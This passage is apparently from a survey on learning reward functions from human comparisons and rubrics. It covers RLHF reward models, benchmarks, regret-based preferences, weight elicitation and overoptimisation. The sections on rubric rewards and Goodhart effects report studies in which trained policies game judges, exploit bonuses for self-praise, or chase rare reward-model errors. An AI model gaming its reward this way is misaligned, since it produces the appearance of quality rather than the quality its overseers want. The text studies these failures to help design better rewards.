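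The missing constant can also change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a game that deducts a point for every step before the player reaches a goal. If a learned reward adds 2 to each step, the player earns a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Both rewards fit comparisons between clips of the same length equally well.

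Suppose a data-cleaning policy receives a penalty of 0.1 for each operation and can stop at any time. Adding 0.2 to every reward turns the penalty into a bonus of 0.1, so the policy would keep running harmless but pointless operations. The designer can avoid this by fixing the number of steps or by giving one reward for the finished table.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train policies without access to a game's score or a robot's reward formula. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

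1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the reward model's output.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and asks a person which is better.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores replaces $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. People could also answer "tie", which counts as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which the program discards. The formula assumes that people almost never get an obvious comparison wrong, so the researchers added a 10% chance that the answer is random. When two clips' total scores differ by 10, this allowance reduces the loss for a wrong answer from 10 to about 3.

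The reward was the average output of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the networks' predictions differed most for people to compare. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Most of the labellers were contractors who received one or two sentences of instructions per task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. For reference, the researchers also used synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

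On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although the results varied more. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels:

| Game | Compared with training on the game's real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
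| Seaquest | Synthetic labels came close, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | As Seaquest with synthetic labels, but with human labels the policy never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels brought large improvements but never matched it |
| Enduro | Human labels did better |

In most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.

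The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

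Labelling was cheap. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

### Learned rewards against written ones

Experiments with Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run to the right, give direct evidence that a learned reward can work better than a hand-written one. The hand-written reward included a bonus for staying upright, and Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to prefer clips in which the robot was upright. The human labels worked much better than synthetic labels calculated from the hand-written reward. They concluded that the human judgements guided learning better than the simple bonus did.

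However, the labellers followed a written guide that put standing upright first, then height if the robot had fallen, and used speed to break ties. People had still chosen the criteria in advance, but nobody had to turn them into a weighted formula. Similarly, in Enduro, learning from the real score is difficult because a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, but the labellers gave credit for getting closer to passing one.

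Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on the robot tasks than policies trained on the true reward, even though every label came from that reward. One possible reason is that the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the cause may instead be the scale of the rewards or a training setting that encourages exploration. Whatever the cause, a learned reward can be easier to train on than the true reward. The learned reward can't have described these tasks better, because the true reward was also the measure of success.

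A reward model can learn from human labels only what the labellers can see. The robots' original rewards included a penalty for using too much force, but the researchers removed it because force isn't visible in a video.

### What happened when the researchers changed the method

Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally could repeat endlessly. The first clips come from a policy that can barely play, and a reward model trained only on those clips learns only part of what makes a good player. As the policy improves, it reaches situations the labels don't cover. The success classifiers for robots needed fresh examples during training for the same reason.

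A cleaning policy could go wrong in the same way. The reward model might learn from an untrained policy's tables that deleting every row is bad. But it would have few chances to learn to tell a right correction from a plausible wrong one, because the policy wouldn't yet produce many of either.

Longer clips made each comparison more useful, although they were less useful per frame. On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. Very short clips saved little labelling time because people needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip.

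The researchers also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The robot results show that comparisons can work better than scores even when the scores contain no human error or inconsistency.

### From games to language models

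*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People compared whole summaries, some of them generated by the policy in training, and the researchers could repeat the labelling and training in rounds. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from the same prompt overlap so much that shuffling them into the dataset caused overfitting, so the developers kept them together and averaged their losses.

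A typical reward model today is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open models from a September 2025 leaderboard, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 and ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. One of them, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, learned from about 80,000 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Many developers instead use generative reward modelling, in which a general language model reads two answers and explains which is better.

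The leaderboard belongs to *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, with new prompts from people, and models score about 20 points lower on it. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 cases in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. Most have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% of those cases right instead of 50%. Another concern is that training data may overlap with the benchmark, and Skywork removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the original benchmark's prompts.

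A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that their newer benchmark correlates highly with later performance, but other researchers have found weaker links:

| Study | What it compared with later performance | Correlation |
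|---|---|---|
| *R-Align* (2026) | Accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *PRMB* (2026) | RewardBench 2 rankings, for choosing replies in counselling | 0.63 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) | Rankings on its own benchmark of personal preferences | 0.26 and 0.37 |

*R-Align* tested generative reward models, and on one benchmark they all scored between 73% and 76%. With such a narrow range, a strong correlation between these scores and later performance would be surprising. A stricter score on the same benchmark, which also took the models' reasoning into account, had a correlation of 0.95 with later performance. Someone choosing a reward model for data cleaning should still test it on pairs of tables from their own policy, because none of these benchmarks covers that task.

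### Judging decisions as well as rewards

The 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In one clip they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash. In another, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

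They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much it falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with $k$ steps is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(r_1 + \dots + r_k + V^*(s_k)\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the policy could still earn from state $s$.

Suppose the best possible return from a dirty table is 1. In one clip, the policy looks up the missing ages in another database, which earns nothing yet but keeps a return of 1 possible. In the other, it deletes the incomplete rows, which earns 0.3 immediately but limits the return to 0.7. Deleting the rows has the higher total reward (0.3 versus 0) but also the higher regret (0.3 versus 0). The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 57% of people will prefer deleting the rows if they judge by total reward, but only 43% will if they judge by regret.

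Knox and colleagues tested the two theories with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. They taught people the rules and payoffs and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Predictions based on regret had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

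Rewards learned by assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned by assuming total reward when the training set was small, and both methods always succeeded when it was large. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward method. Without those comparisons, it did worse than driving at random.

Regret is harder to use because it depends on the best possible future, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. Later researchers have tried to avoid this problem. *SP3O* (2026) uses a compromise between total reward and regret that doesn't require people to know the best course of action. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret to train a language model directly on preferences.

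Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer instead. Teaching people to calculate either total reward or regret shifted their choices in the same game towards whichever measure they had been taught. In a different game, only the training in total reward had a clear effect, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also shifted choices towards total reward. Asking about better decision-making had no significant effect. Only nine people answered each version of the question, so a small effect would have been easy to miss.

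Christiano and colleagues had similarly told their contractors to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the player got there. This probably brought the labels closer to what the method assumed.

For data cleaning, it is simpler to compare finished tables that started from the same dirty table. Regret and total reward then give the same predictions, provided the operations have predictable results, because both attempts have the same starting point and no reward remains to be earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole attempts partly for this reason. But comparing finished tables doesn't show which of the six operations made one table better than the other.

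Luck complicates the judgement further. If a policy makes a correction that is 90% likely to be right and it turns out wrong, one labeller may reject the result while another approves of the decision. People may also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated users with attitudes to risk like those psychologists have described. A method that assumed these users maximised expected value kept making worse choices, even with more comparisons. But when the simulated users did maximise expected value, allowing for other attitudes to risk made learning less efficient.

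### Comparing the quality of texts

*QuRating* applies comparisons to data quality on a large scale. Wettig and colleagues wanted to choose good training text for language models. The FineWeb-Edu developers had a language model rate one page at a time, but Wettig and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo two texts and asked one of four questions:

- Which has the more polished and beautiful writing style?
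- Which contains more facts and trivia?
- Which has more educational value?
- Which requires more expertise to understand?

GPT-3.5-turbo judged 250,000 pairs for each question. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a particular position. They averaged several answers into a soft label and used human judgements only as a check. On pairs with an obvious difference, GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with the researchers more than 97% of the time on three questions and 92% of the time on the one about facts and trivia.

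A smaller model then learned to give each text four scores, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Its scores matched more than 93% of GPT-3.5-turbo's judgements on new pairs of texts. The researchers used the model to score a collection of 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion of them in various ways, and trained a new language model on each selection.

The obvious way to select is to take the texts with the highest scores. The alternative is to draw texts at random, with better ones more likely to come up:

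$$p(\text{text}) \propto e^{s/\tau}$$

Here $s$ is the text's score, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and $\tau$ controls how much the score matters. With $\tau$ near 0, only the highest-scoring texts are drawn. With $\tau = 2$, a text that scores one standard deviation above another is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn next.

The table shows the average score on ten tasks, where higher is better, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Random selection gave a task score of 44.9 and a perplexity of 8.96.

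| Criterion | Task score, top only | Task score, sampled | Perplexity, top only | Perplexity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |

For educational value, sampling texts and taking only the top ones tied on the average task score, but sampling improved on random selection in all ten tasks. Taking only the top texts always made at least one task worse. Wettig and colleagues explain that the top texts don't cover the full range of language. The most educational texts, for example, may include too little everyday writing.

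Sampling also limits the damage from errors in the scores. Some texts scored highly for educational value because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught nothing. Taking only the top texts made the selection much more uneven across topics, occupations and regions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives a related reason to keep some randomness in filters: no set of good examples covers every kind of good text.

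The models had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the advantage of sampling may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the best selection scored 46.7 on the ten tasks, about the same as the 46.8 for random selection with 50% more training text.

A mixture of the texts sampled for each of the four criteria scored 45.7, a point below educational value alone, perhaps because a quarter of the mixture was sampled for writing style, the weakest criterion. Each question asked about only one quality, so a million comparisons did not show how much educational value to give up for better writing.

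## Keeping named criteria and learning their weights

People's choices can also set the weights for named criteria, as long as choosing means giving up some of one criterion to get more of another.

### From choices to weights

Suppose the criteria are completeness, accuracy (here, the share of filled cells that are right) and retained rows, with weights $c$, $a$ and $k$. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change which table scores highest, so we can make them add up to 1. The possible weights then form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one criterion.

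If a person prefers table $X$ to table $Y$, the reward agrees with that choice only if

$$c\,(C_X - C_Y) + a\,(A_X - A_Y) + k\,(K_X - K_Y) \ge 0$$

where $C$, $A$ and $K$ are the tables' scores. This inequality cuts the triangle along a straight line and rules out the weights on one side. Here are three choices, with scores for completeness, accuracy and rows in that order:

| Preferred table | Rejected table | Inequality | Share of the triangle left |
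|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps left empty (0.9, 0.9, 1) | Gaps filled with guesses (1, 0.8, 1) | $a \ge c$ | 50% |
| Gaps left empty (0.9, 0.9, 1) | Incomplete rows deleted (1, 0.9, 0.8) | $k \ge c/2$ | 40% |
| Doubtful rows deleted (0.9, 1, 0.9) | Gaps left empty (0.9, 0.9, 1) | $a \ge k$ | 23% |

No criterion can now outweigh accuracy, but the remaining weights still range from an equal split to accuracy alone. A good fourth question would cut this area roughly in half. For example, we could ask whether the person would give up a fifth of the rows for a tenth more accuracy. "Yes" would leave 13% of the original triangle and "no" would leave 10%. Asking about a twentieth of the rows instead would rule out no weights, because the third answer already implies "yes".

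With hard cuts like these, one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, weights that disagree with an answer become less likely but not impossible.

Weights can't explain some choices. If nobody can measure accuracy, the two cleaned versions of the toy table tie on completeness and rows. The inequality is then $0 \ge 0$ for any weights, no matter how often people choose the version without the invented age of 88. Including a few tied pairs is therefore an easy way to find out whether a criterion is missing.

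### From a task description to a reward

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build a three-step procedure around this geometry.

The designer first lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. On a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. The designer then picks something measurable for each underlying objective, such as trip time in seconds. Postcodes in a mailing list matter because they help letters arrive, so the share of letters returned undelivered is a better measure than the share of postcodes filled in.

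The second step removes redundant or expensive measurements. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and gives each variable a cost. A variable is covered if the designer measures it or if all of its direct causes are covered. Suppose wrong postcodes and wrong street names cause returned letters, which cause lost customers. If these four variables cost 1, 2, 5 and 20 to measure, in that order, the cheapest way to cover lost customers is to measure wrong postcodes and wrong street names, for a total of 3.

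Shi and Knox prove that a selection works exactly when it blocks every path from the graph's starting points to the variables the designer cares about. Finding such a selection is a standard problem called minimum cut, which existing algorithms solve quickly. But the result depends on the graph being complete. Letters also come back because people move house, and if the graph omits this, the reward will too. The graph's arrows also don't show how strong each effect is. Replacing outcomes with their causes could bring back the unsafe shaping that Knox warned about in the driving audit.

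The third step fits the weights. The program finds a central point in the region of remaining weights and uses it to construct two results whose comparison would cut the region. The number of questions grows as $n \log \kappa$, where $n$ is the number of criteria, $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the size of the initial region and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. With five criteria and $R = 1$, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises $n \log \kappa$ by only 37%, because each answer removes a substantial share of the remaining region.

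This figure comes from existing work on optimisation. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so they have not shown that people can answer the questions or that a policy trained on the resulting reward behaves well. Every question cuts through the remaining region of weights, so either answer leaves some weights and the answers can never conflict, whatever the person says. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but someone answering at random would also end up with precise, conflict-free weights. Repeating a few questions would catch random answers.

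Invented results may also be hard to judge. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving simulator in which people were asked the question a method had picked as most informative. They had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The researchers instead showed routes that were each the best possible under some plausible set of weights. A cleaning project could likewise have people compare tables that a sensible policy might produce.

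### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the weights a designer writes as evidence about the weights the designer actually wants. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, so it is a good guide in those situations but may be a poor one elsewhere.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer's maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour on them. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through it.

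Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights and $w$ the true ones. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average criterion scores of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces on the designer's maps. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

So a designer is more likely to write weights that lead to truly good behaviour on those maps, and $\beta$ represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w$. The weight on lava stays as uncertain as before, because the maps contain no evidence about it. The robot samples likely weights and picks the route with the best worst-case score.

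In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and the reward used only raw sensor readings. All methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

Suppose a designer tests a data-cleaning reward on customer ages, where every extreme value is a typo. If the same reward is then used on readings from a radiation monitor, a policy that follows it literally might delete the one event that matters. A cautious policy would leave extreme readings alone, because the customer data contain no evidence about the value of a real extreme reading. But such a policy also avoids everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold. They didn't test the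 method on rewards written by ordinary users.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the idea to make rewards easier to write. Normally a designer adjusts one set of weights until it works in every test situation, and fixing one situation often breaks another. Here the designer writes a separate reward $\tilde w_i$ for each situation $M_i$, and the program combines them:

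$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

The researchers tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new situations, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 69.8% smaller.

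In further tests on grid maps, the method worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types or all five, it did about as well as the usual method. It saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies tested whether people can turn a known goal into numbers. Deciding on a goal may be harder. The method also assumes that one set of true weights applies everywhere. That may hold for five customer databases, but combining rewards for an auditor's table and a mailing list would produce a compromise that suits neither.

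### Named rules for language models

A language model can check criteria that are hard to compute with an ordinary program. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this to train OpenAI models to respond well to unsafe requests. Their criteria are yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

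$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. The sum also includes broader scores, such as the probability that an answer is ideal, which makes 18 to 23 terms depending on the type of request.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write a set of answers, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They already knew how these answers should rank, so nobody had to rank them. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

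The trained model scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained with ordinary human feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. In one experiment, some labellers favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this in a learned reward model often means collecting new labels, whereas researchers can edit a named rule.

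The method needs a capable grader. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. The fitted weights reproduce a ranking that the researchers had already decided on. The method therefore suits a company with a detailed policy, but a data-cleaning team couldn't use it to find out how many rows a point of completeness is worth.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, like an exam marking scheme, and a language model acts as the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each question. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights for these categories by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

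$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, so it decides for itself how to weigh the criteria. The researchers compared this version with other rewards on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
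| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question. The weighted sum, whose weights can be read, did worse overall than the single rating. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both during training and in the main medical test, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that particular judge. A multiple-choice science test doesn't have this problem, and there the single rating with a rubric gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over the single rating without one.

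### Learning the weights in a rubric

A judge may be more decisive about some criteria than others, which gives those criteria more influence even when the weights are equal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to correct for this by using true labels to rescale each criterion. With the smaller of their two judges, rescaling lowered the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the noise in an indecisive judge's scores.

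They then compared three kinds of weights in ten settings. Learned weights beat equal ones in nine, while the benchmark's official weights did worse than equal ones in four. But the correct order in these tests depended only on the number of criteria met, which treats all criteria as equally important. The learned weights were correcting for the judge's uneven scores, so the results don't show whether the official weights match anyone's priorities. With the smaller judge, capping extreme scores raised the share from 75.8% to 80.2%, while learning weights raised it to only 76.2%.

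Another approach is to ask a language model which criteria matter more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a method that does this for every pair of criteria in the rubric and turns the answers into weights. These weights predicted preferred answers up to 5.79% better than equal weights did. But twenty criteria require 190 comparisons, and the paper warns that the model may not know enough to set priorities in a field like medicine.

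Weights can also be learned from overall marks, though this is much harder when graders don't add up points to reach them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes fitting students' exam marks with a weighted sum of the criteria each answer met. On three of four questions, the weighted sum explained about 99% of the variation in marks, and the weights were close to the whole points in the marking scheme. On the fourth, it explained only 54%. Thirteen students had full marks on that question with no criteria ticked, because the graders had judged their answers as a whole, and 17% of the answers had manual adjustments.

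Labelling each criterion separately gives more information than only choosing the better answer overall. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a program can use the separate marks of two answers to work out which one wins, but can't recover the marks from the winner. For a cleaned table, separate marks would also show whether the labellers disagree about the facts or about the weights.

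### How policies game rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected as unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

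Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. A judge of cleaned tables might likewise accept "looked up in a reference source" as proof that a new postcode is right.

The second problem remained even with a stronger judge. The three frontier models compared answers from the medical model trained with that judge against answers from the original. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

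The rubrics may explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded true claims or the absence of unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met of the other kind fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance would help. A cleaning rubric could easily have the same fault, since "every change has a stated reason" is simpler to write and check than "no correct value was changed".

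No people graded the answers, so the frontier models may have been wrong about which were better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this uncertainty by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, and the score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

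Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to game. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with a fixed rubric. On new medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the score from the judge used in training rose to 72%. They then ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earned a reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were ignored, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

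### When a criterion is missing

Language models that write rubrics can leave out essential requirements, and *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earn full reward as a result. Changing the weights cannot make up for a missing requirement. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a method that learns the criteria themselves from people's choices. It proposes written rules that explain individual choices, then condenses them into a short list that people can still read and edit.

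Katz and colleagues kept four named criteria (staying in lane, keeping speed, facing forward and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth learned by a neural network. Fifteen drivers each made 100 choices between simulated routes. With learned weights for the four named criteria alone, the best routes for nearly all the drivers were almost identical.

Adding the learned criterion improved predictions of new choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. One driver's network learned a preference for the space to the left of the other car, which none of the named criteria covered. The method took far fewer labels than the thousands of comparisons needed for Atari games, and the four original weights were still readable. But the learned criterion also responded to speed, heading and collisions, which overlapped with the named criteria, so the original weights no longer showed the whole trade-off.

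The exception was the driver whose choices the four named criteria already predicted best. Adding the learned criterion didn't improve the predictions for this driver, who was also the only one whose best route under the new reward was unsafe. A designer should therefore test the named criteria on new choices first, and add a learned criterion only if they predict those choices poorly.

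## How far a learned reward can be optimised before true quality falls

Training a policy on a reward model pushes it towards the tables with the highest scores, whether those scores come from the tables' quality or from errors in the reward model.

### Why the top scores are the least reliable

Suppose the quality of candidate tables follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero across all tables, and the model picks the better of two random tables 75% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 tables has an average score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error.

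Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal, and both average zero, then the tables with a score of $s$ have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the genuine part of the score from a half to four fifths.

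Errors of this kind exaggerate the gains, but they don't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Overoptimisation needs a different kind of error. Suppose a second reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one table in 10,000, good or bad, contains an odd pattern that earns it a score of 100. The average error is only about 0.01. This is what happens when someone picks the top scorer:

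| Tables to choose from | Normal error: winner's score | Normal error: winner's quality | Rare large error: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The second model leads to better choices up to 1,000 tables. A set of 100,000 tables almost certainly includes one with the odd pattern, and the chosen table is no better than one picked at random.

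### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The odd pattern is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection for high scores when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to that of unselected outputs. If the errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality keeps rising.

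Developers often try to contain reward errors by penalising a policy for moving away from where it started. They measure the distance with the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

A divergence of 1 means that the trained policy's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were before training. Training maximises the policy's average score minus a constant times this divergence.

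The penalty works poorly against rare, enormous errors. In the example, the starting policy produces a table with the odd pattern once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that does so 5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.26, and its average score rises by about 5. Real improvement at the same KL divergence would raise the average by at most 0.72. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have truly heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in quality.

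To check whether real reward models have this problem, they then scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

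This evidence is reassuring about those two models but not conclusive. The researchers measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, because the texts' true quality was unknown. Their favourable result for light tails also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which they consider unlikely in practice. Quality can still fall under a light-tailed reward if the model's mistakes become systematic in unfamiliar outputs.

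### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested how optimising against a reward model affects the quality of summaries. The researchers trained several policies on the same reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each was optimised, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

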